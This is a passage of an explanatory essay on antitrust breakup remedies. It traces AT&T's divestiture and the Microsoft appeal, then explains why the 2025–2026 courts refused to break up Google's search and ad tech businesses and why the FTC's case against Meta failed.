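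Competition in equipment also increased, though some of it began before the breakup. By early 1984, the FCC's registration records already covered thousands of manufacturers of customer equipment. The breakup added more competition because Western Electric no longer shared an owner with the local companies, which bought most of the industry's network equipment. Crandall's *After the Breakup* finds that equipment prices fell as competition replaced regulation.

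The results for local service were less favorable. Behr and Isikoff (1984) include a forecast from before the split that customers would pay at least 50% more. According to the Federal Judicial Center's history, local rates did rise, though it gives no figure, and customers reported less satisfaction with their service. But Reason's *Telephone Man* (1991), a review of Crandall's book, reports faster productivity growth and no evidence of worse quality. Crandall estimated that the number of low-income families with a telephone was at most 2% or 3% lower than it would otherwise have been.

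These findings are consistent if customers were annoyed at having to deal with several companies, even though their calls were as clear as before. The breakup was also not the only cause of higher local rates. Competition was already threatening the long-distance profits that kept local prices low, and Behr and Isikoff expected local rates to rise even without the breakup, only more slowly.

Through later mergers, the eight companies of 1984 became parts of three. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry's markets to competition, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996) ended the decree as of February 8 that year. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX, the regional company for New York and New England, and became Verizon in 2000 after acquiring GTE, another telephone company. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought two other regional companies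 and then, in 2005, AT&T for $16 billion. It took the AT&T name and bought BellSouth the next year. The last regional company, U.S. West, is now part of Lumen.

Crandall is right that the mergers show the separation of local and long-distance service did not last, but it may still have been useful in 1984. By 2005 customers could make calls over mobile networks and the internet, so owning the local telephone lines gave a company much less power to block its rivals.

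### Could equal-access rules have been enough?

Crandall's more serious objection is that the breakup was unnecessary. *Costly Exercises in Futility* (Crandall, 2003) argues that regulators could have kept AT&T whole and ordered its local companies to connect every carrier on equal terms. Canada opened its long-distance market in 1992 and 1993, and the European Union did so in 1998. Neither divided its telephone companies. Crandall finds that long-distance prices fell faster there than in the United States, and that Canada achieved as much competition in five years as the United States had in 20. He concludes that the Justice Department should have challenged the FCC's policies instead of AT&T.

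The main reply is that American regulators had already tried to open the market while AT&T owned the local networks, with poor results. When MCI began offering ordinary long-distance calls in 1974, the FCC tried to stop it, and a federal appeals court had to overrule the FCC to keep the agency "on the competitive track" (Kramer 2022, *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup*). Greene calculated that it took from 1968 to 1978 just to establish the principle of competition so that AT&T could no longer dispute it.

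Greene also considered a conduct remedy, an injunction that court-appointed officials would enforce. He wrote that for 30 years AT&T had moved from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators, courts or new technology blocked each one. An order specific enough to enforce would therefore miss the next practice. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the agency had never been capable of effective enforcement. The court would have needed a large permanent staff to do better, and Greene saw no reason to expect it to succeed.

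Canada and Europe are good evidence that a telephone market can be opened without a breakup, but they acted years after the American breakup and could learn from it. The American results cannot show whether equal access alone would have been enough, because the decree imposed it together with separate ownership. Crandall's alternative would have required a regulator willing and able to police AT&T, and in 1982 the FCC had not shown that it was either.

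## Microsoft, 2000–2001: what a court must establish before ordering a breakup

Unlike AT&T, which agreed to its breakup, Microsoft fought the one that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered in June 2000. A federal appeals court threw out the order a year later, before Microsoft had split up. The court still agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, so it had to explain why a proven violation might not justify a breakup. Its explanation is now a major legal obstacle to breaking up a company that grew without mergers.

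### How Microsoft protected Windows

By the late 1990s, Windows ran on nearly all personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Customers chose Windows because it had the most programs, and developers wrote for it because it had the most customers. Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java software threatened this cycle because they worked on several operating systems. If developers wrote for Navigator or Java instead of Windows, customers could switch systems without losing their programs. Engineers call such software middleware because it sits between the operating system and other programs.

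Microsoft made it hard for rival middleware to reach users. Its contracts stopped computer makers from promoting other browsers. It mixed Internet Explorer's code into Windows so that deleting the browser's files would cripple the system. It also threatened to retaliate against Intel for helping Java.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998. After a 76-day trial without a jury, Jackson found that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly, had tried to monopolize browsers, and had tied Internet Explorer to Windows, so customers who wanted Windows had to take the browser too.

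### Jackson's order

Settlement talks failed after nearly four months, and Jackson adopted the plaintiffs' breakup plan almost unchanged. His order and reasons are in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The plan would have given Windows and Microsoft's other operating systems to one company and everything else, including Office, Internet Explorer and the travel site Expedia, to another. An independent owner of Office would have had good reason to sell versions for rival operating systems, and those versions would have made Windows easier to replace.

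Staff, equipment and intellectual property would have gone with the business that used them. Jackson assigned code shared by both businesses to the applications company. The operating-system company would have received a permanent, free license to use and modify that code, except that it could not modify the browser.

Ordinary shareholders could have owned stock in both companies, as Standard Oil's did after 1911. But current or former employees, officers and directors with more than 5% of Microsoft's votes, including Bill Gates, could have kept shares in only one. For ten years, the decree would also have barred the two companies from merging, forming joint ventures or giving each other technical information that outside developers lacked.

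Microsoft had four months to propose a detailed plan and, once its appeals ended, 12 months to complete the separation. CNN Money's *Judge orders Microsoft split* (2000) called the breakup potentially the largest court-initiated split since AT&T.

Jackson ordered all this without hearing witnesses on the remedy. Microsoft had requested months to gather evidence, followed by a second trial. Jackson replied that the company had known from the start that it might face a breakup. He also wrote that the proposed testimony was mostly predictions, which he considered unreliable, and that cross-examination would do little to test them.

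### Why the appeals court threw it out

Seven judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), and they objected most strongly to the lack of a hearing on the breakup. Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses, including Robert Crandall, the critic of the Standard Oil and AT&T breakups, who would have testified that past breakups had not lowered prices or raised output. The economist Richard Schmalensee would have predicted that the price of Windows would triple if the company were split, but the plaintiffs' experts expected the split to benefit society. The judges held that a disagreement about the future is still a factual dispute, which a trial judge must resolve by hearing evidence.

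Jackson had also explained the remedy in only four paragraphs. He wrote that Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing, had not changed its practices and had proved untrustworthy, and that the plaintiffs had "some entitlement to a remedy of their choice" because they had won. One sentence of his memorandum listed the usual aims of an antitrust remedy, but he never explained how a split would achieve them. Microsoft's record was a fair reason to doubt that it would obey a conduct remedy, but it did not show that splitting the company in two would increase competition.

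The case had also become narrower. The appeals court reversed the finding on browser monopolization because the plaintiffs had not properly defined a browser market or shown that anything protected it from new competitors. It sent the tying claim back to be decided under a stricter standard. It upheld only the claim that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly, and only in part. Since Jackson had chosen the breakup to remedy three violations together, the appeals court could not assume that he would have chosen it for one.

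Finally, Jackson had been giving secret interviews since September 1999, on the condition that reporters publish nothing until his final judgment. One reporter is said to have taped ten hours of them. Jackson told reporters that Gates had "a Napoleonic concept of himself", and he explained the breakup with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention. In February 2000 he had said he was unsure whether he was competent to restructure Microsoft.

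The appeals court found no actual bias but concluded that a reasonable observer would question Jackson's impartiality. It sent the case to a new judge but disqualified Jackson only from the date of the breakup order, so his factual findings stood.

The new judge could have corrected these faults by holding a proper hearing and writing a fuller opinion. It would have been harder to follow the appeals court's guidance on what that opinion had to establish.

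### Causation

To prove the violation, the plaintiffs had to show only that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly, not that Navigator or Java would have become a true rival to Windows. The court admitted that this test was "rather edentulous", or toothless. It reasoned that nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed without a monopolist's interference, and that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to crush rivals early.

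The D.C. Circuit adopted the view of a leading treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp that structural relief, such as a breakup, requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the market power. Without that evidence, the judge should only forbid the conduct.

Suppose a company with 90% of a market illegally pays stores not to stock a new rival's product. If the rival would probably have taken a third of the market, the payments preserved much of the monopoly, and a breakup could restore some of the lost competition. If the rival would have failed anyway, the payments would still be illegal, but the company would have kept its 90% without them, and a breakup would take away a position it had won lawfully.

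Judging by the trial findings, Microsoft's case looked more like the one with the weak rival. Jackson himself had found insufficient evidence that, without Microsoft's actions, Navigator and Java would already have produced genuine competition among operating systems. That finding would have counted against the plaintiffs in a new hearing.

The test is awkward because a monopolist that destroys a rival early enough also destroys the best evidence of what the rival might have become. The court counts this uncertainty against the monopolist when deciding liability, but against the plaintiffs when choosing a remedy. It justified the difference mainly as caution, since the long-term benefits of a breakup are rarely certain. The distinction is reasonable because a breakup is hard to undo.

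The test is also more flexible than defendants sometimes suggest. The court told the new judge to "consider" causation, and wrote that a judge unconvinced of the link "may well conclude" that divestiture was inappropriate. It did not require proof that the monopoly would have disappeared. Its decision binds only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., although judges elsewhere can follow it. Judges later applied the test to Google.

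### Unitary companies

The appeals court also told the new judge to consider whether Microsoft was a unitary company, meaning one that had grown as a single business. A company assembled through mergers often still has internal boundaries where a court can divide it, as Standard Oil did, but a unitary company may have none. The court's example of a unitary company was United Shoe Machinery, which had a single plant.

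Microsoft had offered testimony that it had a single department each for sales, basic research, legal work, finance, purchasing and product support. A split might have forced each new company to build its own version of every department.

No court tested these claims, because the plaintiffs stopped seeking a breakup before the new judge held a hearing. Even if proven, the claims would not have settled whether Microsoft could be split. AT&T had divided businesses that shared buildings and switches, though it was a willing defendant. The unitary-company argument is therefore better evidence of a breakup's difficulty than of its impossibility.

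The judges also worried about how much the market had changed. Six years had passed since the earliest conduct at issue, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

### Why mergers are different

The Supreme Court has been much more willing to order divestiture when the violation is an acquisition. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961), the government challenged du Pont's ownership of 23% of General Motors. Du Pont sold paints and fabrics to carmakers, and its stake gave it an advantage over General Motors' other suppliers. The Court had already held that the purchase violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act.

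The trial judge had let du Pont keep the shares but transferred most of the voting rights to du Pont's shareholders, mainly because a sale would have had serious tax and market consequences. The Supreme Court rejected this and ordered du Pont to dispose of all the stock within ten years. It called divestiture the "most drastic, but most effective" antitrust remedy. It held that hardship to private owners cannot excuse an ineffective remedy, and that once the government has proved a violation, judges should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favor.

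In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a factory. Ford had bought the Autolite brand and Autolite's only American spark-plug plant in 1961. Before then, Ford had been a major customer that independent manufacturers competed to supply. After nine days of hearings on the remedy, the trial judge ordered Ford to sell the plant and brand, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

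Selling the plant was not enough to make it a competitor again, so the order also barred Ford from making spark plugs for ten years and required it to buy half its plugs from the plant for five years. *Divestiture of Illegally Held Assets*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, warns that divestiture is not always as simple as selling stock. Many more problems arise when a court must separate physical assets that a company has already absorbed.

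These rulings are consistent with the Microsoft decision because they involved a different kind of violation. The plaintiff gets the benefit of the doubt under du Pont but needs stronger evidence under Microsoft. In a merger case, the purchase is itself the violation, so selling what the company bought directly reverses it. Microsoft's violation was a set of contracts, threats and design choices. Splitting Windows from Office would not have reversed any of them, so the plaintiffs needed another reason to think it would restore competition.

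Two later Supreme Court cases make judges more cautious about ambitious remedies of any kind. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rivals poor access to its telephone network. It warned that forced sharing would make judges act as "central planners" who set prices and terms. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it upheld an injunction against some limits on benefits for college athletes, but cautioned that judges can harm competition by continuing to supervise a detailed decree.

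Neither case involved a breakup, and the warnings in them can support arguments for or against one. A breakup leaves the judge with much less to supervise afterward, but it can take a great deal of planning, as Greene's rulings on AT&T illustrate.

### Divestiture in suits by states and private companies

*California v. American Stores* (1990) lets states and private plaintiffs seek divestiture. California had sued to undo one supermarket chain's purchase of another, although the FTC had already settled its own objections to the deal. The Supreme Court based its ruling on Section 16 of the Clayton Act, which provides for injunctions. States and private plaintiffs suing under that section must show that they themselves are threatened with a loss, and a court can refuse relief if they waited too long to sue.

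For three decades after that ruling, no private plaintiff had an order of this kind upheld on appeal. JD Supra attributes the rarity partly to defenses based on delay and to the availability of money damages. The exception was Steves and Sons, a door maker that bought doorskins, the molded outer layers of its doors, from JELD-WEN. JELD-WEN had acquired a competing doorskin business in 2012, and Steves sued under Section 16 four years after the merger (Danilewitz and Morsch, *Steves v. JELD-WEN*).

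The court tripled the jury's award to more than $175 million, according to Freshfields' *Fourth Circuit opens the door to divestitures in private merger challenges*. The trial judge also ordered JELD-WEN to sell the plant it had acquired in Towanda, Pennsylvania. A court-appointed official would auction the plant if the order survived appeal. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, upheld the order in 2021 and called the case "a poster child for divestiture". Damages could not solve the problem because Steves would probably have collapsed once its supply contract ended that September.

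The court rejected JELD-WEN's argument that Steves had sued too late. WilmerHale's *Fourth Circuit Affirms First Ever Decision Requiring Divestiture in Private Antitrust Case* (2021) explains that the relevant delay began when Steves could have discovered its injury. That was in 2014, when JELD-WEN gave notice that it would end the contract. A company can therefore face a private divestiture suit years after a merger closes. But both cases involved acquisitions, so they do not make it easier to break up a company that grew on its own.

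### Why the government settled

On September 6, 2001, the Justice Department (2001) announced that it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft or pursue the tying claim. It cited the appeals court's opinion and the need for "prompt, effective and certain relief". Politics may also have mattered. *Justice Department drops Microsoft case* (Gullo, 2001) described the Bush administration as reversing the Clinton administration's strategy. But the legal reasons alone could plausibly explain the decision, because even a more determined department would have needed a long new hearing and better evidence of causation to win a breakup.

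Two months later, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice and Microsoft Corporation Reach Effective Settlement on Antitrust Lawsuit* (2001) announced a conduct remedy lasting at least five years. Computer makers could install rival middleware, and Microsoft could not retaliate against them or demand exclusive deals. Microsoft had to license Windows to the largest computer makers on uniform terms and disclose the technical interfaces its own middleware used to work with Windows. A technical committee of three experts would help check its compliance.

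Nine states joined the settlement. Another nine and the District of Columbia refused and asked the new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, for tougher terms. They wanted Microsoft to release Internet Explorer's source code for anyone to use free of charge, though they did not ask for a breakup. After 32 days of hearings, Kollar-Kotelly rejected this proposal because she considered it a "de facto divestiture" without enough evidence of causation to support it. She adopted a decree much like the settlement.

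Massachusetts was the only state to appeal, and two trade associations that objected to the federal settlement also appealed. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004), the D.C. Circuit rejected all their challenges to the remedy. It agreed that a free license would confiscate much of the value of Microsoft's investment in the browser, so the causation test for structural remedies should apply. A plaintiff cannot avoid the test just by leaving the company's ownership unchanged.

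### Whether the conduct remedy worked

The objectors argued that the decree let Microsoft keep the fruits of its illegal conduct. The appeals court defined those fruits narrowly, as Microsoft's freedom from the threat of rival middleware. The remedy therefore had to reopen middleware's routes to users, but it did not have to end the Windows monopoly or make up for Netscape's losses. This definition largely decided the appeal, because a ban on exclusive contracts could achieve that narrow aim but probably not the broader one.

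The decree let computer makers hide Internet Explorer but left its code in Windows. The trade associations objected that hiding the icon would not help a rival browser win over developers, who care about which code a computer contains. The court answered that computer makers had avoided installing a second browser because of the cost of supporting two, and that this cost would disappear once they could hide Microsoft's. Removing the code could also have damaged other programs that relied on it.

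Both sides can cite later events. Internet Explorer lost much of its market to Firefox and then Chrome. When the decree expired in 2011, after several extensions, the Justice Department credited it with protecting competition in middleware. The decree may also have deterred Microsoft from obstructing Google, which many people in the early 2000s reached through Internet Explorer. But Windows still ran the great majority of personal computers in 2011, and Netscape had lost the browser contest before the decree began. Smartphones did more to reduce Microsoft's power than middleware on PCs did.

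The decree probably restrained the tactics it banned but did little to end the Windows monopoly. No one knows whether a breakup would have done better, because Microsoft was never split into two companies.

### The findings a judge would need

Together, these decisions suggest what a judge would have to find for a breakup in a monopolization case to survive appeal. The judge would first need to hold a hearing where the company could contest the evidence. The findings would be:

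1. The company broke the law in specific ways, and the breakup addresses those violations rather than claims that the plaintiff lost.
2. The illegal conduct had a significant causal connection to the monopoly, on clearer evidence than the liability phase requires. In a merger case, the purchase itself usually provides this connection.
3. The breakup would take away an identified benefit of the illegal conduct and help restore competition, for reasons the judge can explain.
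4. A conduct remedy would not be enough.
5. Each new company could survive on its own, and there is a workable way to divide the staff, technology and departments that the businesses share.
6. If the plaintiff is a private company, it faces a harm of its own that money cannot repair.

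## Google and Meta, 2025–2026: why recent breakup requests failed

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three federal judges decided cases in which the government wanted to break up Google or Meta, and none ordered a breakup. Judge Amit Mehta in Washington and Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia had each found that Google held illegal monopolies, but Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and Brinkema refused to make it sell its advertising exchange. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved its case against Meta, so that case never had a remedy phase. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the federal agencies' record on breaking up major technology companies at 0–3, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

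### What the government wanted in the search case

For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default on their products. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). A search engine's results improve with data on what its users type and click, and better results attract more searches. The contracts covered about half of all American searches and kept the resulting data from rivals.

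Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts had illegally maintained Google's monopoly. The Justice Department and the states then asked him to end the contracts and make Google sell Chrome, through which many people reach its search engine. They also wanted Google to sell Android, its phone operating system, if the other measures had not increased competition after five years.

The plaintiffs' first proposal, in November 2024, would also have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including the frontier developer Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The plaintiffs dropped the demand in March 2025, before the judge had ruled on it, explaining that evidence from AI companies had convinced them a ban on such stakes might have unintended consequences. They asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

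Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, granted only part of what remained:

| Request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Refused |
| Sell Android later if competition did not improve | Refused |
| Report future AI investments | Refused |
| Stop paying for default placement | Refused |
| Show users a menu of search engines | Refused |
| End exclusive distribution contracts | Ordered, including for the Gemini app |
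| Share search data with qualified competitors | Ordered for some data, but not advertising data |
| Supply search results and ads to qualified competitors | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |

The decree lasts six years, and a technical committee helps to enforce it. Mehta settled its exact wording in December 2025, after another hearing.

### Why Mehta refused to order a sale

Mehta refused to order a breakup partly because he found that the plaintiffs "overreached" by seeking the sale of assets that Google had not used to impose its illegal restraints. The violation consisted of contracts with other companies, and Google could have signed the same contracts without owning a browser. Mehta also refused the AI reporting requirement because he found it unrelated to the illegal conduct.

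Mehta also applied the causation test from the Microsoft case. The plaintiffs argued that the liability findings were enough to justify every remedy they wanted. Google answered that it already had 80% of searches before the illegal period began, that no phone maker or carrier had wanted a different default, and that nothing suggested Apple would have built its own search engine. Mehta thought this argument went "too far", because he had already found that the contracts contributed significantly to maintaining Google's monopoly. But he held that a remedy must reflect the strength of the connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

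Mehta found that the causal link between Google's conduct and its dominance in search justified conduct rules but not a forced sale. Google had also hired skilled engineers, innovated consistently and made shrewd decisions, and Microsoft had been late to adapt its search business to phones. Google's final brief on remedies in the advertising case relied heavily on this part of the ruling (Google, 2025). It quotes Mehta as holding that even a "strong inference" of causation from the liability findings did not justify divestiture.

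Most companies that hold a monopoly for 20 years have some lawful advantages. If those advantages count against a breakup, plaintiffs will struggle to win one against any company that grew mainly by building a good product. They would need evidence of how much of the monopoly would have disappeared without the illegal conduct, which was also the problem in the Microsoft case.

The request to force a sale of Chrome also failed partly because the browser depends on Google's staff and computer systems, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could run it without making it worse for users.

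Finally, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the liability trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedy hearing did. The evidence of this threat was mixed. Searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's American searches had risen 1.5% to 2% since it began showing AI-written summaries above its results, and people rarely used chatbots for commercial searches, the kind that advertisers pay for.

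Mehta therefore relied partly on a prediction that AI might weaken Google's monopoly. Karina Montoya, a critic of both Google rulings, thinks events have since shown the opposite. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after Mehta's decision. Investors evidently did not expect chatbots or the decree to harm the company much, though much of the increase probably reflects enthusiasm for Google's own AI.

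### How the search decree applies to AI products

Mehta wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI, so he included the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, in the ban on exclusive contracts. Google cannot, for example, require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to license the Play Store, nor can it forbid the phone maker to install ChatGPT. Google may still pay for Gemini's placement, but it cannot make revenue-sharing payments depend on keeping the app in place for more than a year.

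AI companies that compete in search can also seek access to the shared search data, subject to security conditions. The data could help their chatbots find current information on the web. The decree does not require Google to share its models or their weights, and it does not change who owns Google DeepMind.

### The search appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the order to be paused during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It wants the D.C. Circuit to reverse the finding of liability, which would also eliminate the remedy. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central claim that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google also objects to the order's data-sharing requirement and its inclusion of AI products.

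The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) contests only Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement, not his decision on Chrome. Mehta had worried that a ban would do substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that receive the payments. The states reply that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

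This narrower dispute could still affect later breakup cases. The department argues that Mehta put other considerations ahead of effective relief and so failed to follow *du Pont*, the 1961 decision that ordered the sale of a stake in General Motors. If the D.C. Circuit agrees, companies will find it harder to resist a sale by arguing that it would harm their business partners. If the court instead limits *du Pont* to mergers, plaintiffs in monopoly cases will lose one of their best precedents.

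In October the two sides jointly asked the court to prioritize the case and hear argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the department filed its final brief on October 21. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, more than six years after the government sued.

### Google's advertising technology

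The second case concerned the software behind the ads on news sites and much of the rest of the web. A website owner, called a publisher, uses an ad server to manage its advertising space and choose which ad to display. Google's ad server is DFP. When someone opens a page, the ad server can request bids from an exchange, which auctions the space to advertisers while the page loads. Google's exchange is AdX. Google also owns AdWords, a tool that many advertisers use to bid.

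In April 2025 Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges. She also found that Google had tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP, so publishers that wanted full access to bids from AdX had to use DFP. Google had acquired DFP by buying DoubleClick, but Brinkema found that the plaintiffs had not shown the purchase to be anticompetitive. They therefore could not rely on the Supreme Court's strong support for divestiture in merger cases.

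The plan in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) had three parts:

- Google would sell AdX to a buyer that the plaintiffs approved, and it would stay out of the exchange business for ten years.
- It would release DFP's "final auction logic", the code that picks the winning ad and its price, under an open-source license. A neutral organization would run the auction.
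- It would sell the rest of DFP if that later proved necessary.

Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads thought this design helped Google. Selling a company is familiar, Garcia told AdExchanger, but this plan introduced a new idea about auction code and made the sale of DFP depend on how Google behaved over the next few years. Google could also argue that the open-source proposal was effectively a breakup. Google's brief cited the 2004 Microsoft appeal, in which the D.C. Circuit had treated the free release of Internet Explorer's code as a kind of divestiture.

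### How long a separation would take

Google described AdX and DFP as tightly integrated products that handle 55 million bid requests per second and cannot be allowed to fail. Because AdX runs on Google's own infrastructure, selling it would require engineers to identify every Google service it relies on, find or write replacements, and then move customers to the new system.

The plaintiffs' timetable gave Google 180 days to identify the code and its dependencies, another 180 days to sign a contract with a buyer, and 90 days to complete the sale. Ownership would change about 15 months after the judgment, but the technical migration could continue afterward. The plaintiffs allowed up to five years for the whole transition, including publication of the auction code, before they could seek penalties.

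Google argued in its brief that selling AdX would be technically and commercially unworkable, and warned of "forced migrations and breaking changes on critical infrastructure".

The judge had to choose between experts who differed greatly in how well they knew the system. According to Google's brief, the plaintiffs' software expert spent only 15 hours reviewing source code and did not examine the code that connects AdX to DFP. Another of their experts, who testified on commercial feasibility, had reviewed no evidence from the case, and their lead technical expert agreed that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. These descriptions come from the defendant, but they identify a real weakness, because an expert who has not studied the connection between two programs is poorly placed to estimate how long it would take to separate them.

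Google's engineers know the code, but their employer benefits if the judge thinks separation will be slow. AT&T's managers had less reason to exaggerate how long separation would take, because their company wanted its breakup to succeed.

### Why Brinkema chose conduct rules

Brinkema announced her decision on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. She found a breakup "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Montoya (2026), a critic, gives the fullest account of her reasoning in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*.

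Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and require too much work from Google, and that data sharing and connections to rivals' products could achieve the same purpose. Google strengthened this argument by offering new concessions during and after the remedy trial. According to Google's brief, even the plaintiffs' lead economist agreed, when Brinkema asked, that well-designed and properly enforced conduct rules would make divestiture unnecessary, an admission that would have weakened their case for a breakup.

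She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases. A tie is a condition on a sale, and a court can end it by prohibiting the condition. The International Salt Company made customers who leased its machines buy its salt too, and the court ordered it to offer the machines on nondiscriminatory terms. Kodak likewise had to sell spare parts to independent repair companies at reasonable prices. Google argued that the plaintiffs' precedents did not help them, because most involved companies that had combined or conspired with one another.

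These cases show what courts have usually done, but they do not establish a rule against other remedies. A tie can also help build a monopoly that outlasts the tie, and Brinkema had found that Google's tie contributed significantly to its monopoly. Banning the tie would not automatically bring back competitors that had left the market or build up those that had never grown.

According to Montoya, Brinkema also criticized the plaintiffs for requesting a sale of AdX without having secured a buyer. Several companies had testified that they were interested but could not commit to a purchase before examining AdX in detail, which Montoya considers normal for any acquisition. Brinkema's objection is partly circular, because serious buyers have little reason to spend money investigating a business that may never be for sale. In the JELD-WEN case, the trial judge ordered a sale first and left an official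 to find the buyer by auction, though a door-parts factory is easier to value than software that runs on its former owner's systems.

The time a breakup would take also counted against it. Brinkema wrote that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to divide the business, although she acknowledged that AI had changed advertising technology less than search. The Department of Justice had argued in its final brief that AI would probably strengthen Google's advantages. Appeals would have added to the delay. According to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*, Brinkema observed during closing arguments that conduct rules could take effect while an appeal was pending, whereas a sale would be harder to enforce.

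The plaintiffs' main reply was that they could not trust Google. The Current reported that their lawyer Matthew Huppert predicted the company would "test boundaries every step of the way", and the department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. Montoya notes that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another and had violated orders from competition authorities abroad. Judge Greene had found a similar pattern persuasive when he approved AT&T's breakup, but Brinkema did not. She held that courts do not impose structural remedies to make certain that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again.

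The government did not win a breakup, but it did win two legal points. The Department of Justice (2026) emphasizes that Brinkema accepted the termination of Google's monopolies as a proper aim of the remedy, over Google's objection. She also agreed that a remedy could cover products outside the monopolized markets. Future plaintiffs can use both points to seek a breakup.

### The ad tech order and the appeal

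Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges. AdX must also send real-time bids to rival ad servers, so publishers can leave DFP without losing those bids. AdWords cannot favor AdX unless doing so meets the advertiser's goals. If these rules work, they will remove much of the benefit Google gained from owning both AdX and DFP.

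The plaintiffs had asked for ten years of supervision and another five years of restrictions. Brinkema accepted Google's proposal of six years, with a monitor to check compliance. She rejected almost all the rules against retaliation and exempted DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers, from the data-sharing and connection requirements. Montoya calls the order a good first step but doubts that the market can change enough in six years, part of which will be spent setting up enforcement.

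Brinkema told the parties to submit a joint version of the final judgment within 30 days of her September 2 order. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that month that the Justice Department had not ruled out an appeal over the breakup. By late October, publishers suing Google in New York were arguing that Google's own appeal should not delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

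### Why the Meta case never reached a remedy

The FTC seemed to have a better case for breaking up Meta. It sued in December 2020, alleging that Meta had maintained a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It proposed separating them again. Because the purchases were the alleged violation, a judge who found Meta liable could have started from the merger cases, in which divestiture is the normal remedy.

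The FTC first had to show that Meta had monopoly power, which depends on what competes with its products. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, a group that included Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but not TikTok or YouTube. Judge Boasberg rejected this definition in November 2025. By then, only about 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, went to content from friends. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. When one of these services became unavailable, many of its users switched to the others.

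The FTC sued Meta under a statute that lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read this to mean that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a current monopoly, regardless of whether it had held one earlier. With TikTok in the market, the FTC could not prove this. Because there was no violation, there was no remedy phase to consider whether Instagram and WhatsApp could be separated from Meta.

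The FTC appealed the Meta ruling to the D.C. Circuit. In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others asked the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. They dispute the agency's account of competition among social media companies and its reading of the law that allows it to sue.

The ruling shows a weakness in challenging acquisitions many years later. Waiting lets the government learn more about a deal's effects, but it also makes it more likely that the market has changed. In a prompt challenge, the government has less evidence of those effects, because the purchased company may have few customers and no proven ability to become a rival. Instagram, for example, had about a dozen employees when Facebook agreed to buy it.

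### The European Commission's position

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, was more open to breaking up Google's advertising business. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion, finding that DFP had given AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google's buying tools had steered advertisers toward AdX.

The Commission ordered Google to end these practices and gave it 60 days to propose a solution to its conflicts of interest. If the proposal was inadequate, the Commission could impose its own remedy, possibly including a sale (Digiday, *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges*). In November 2025, Google proposed changes to its products but not a breakup.

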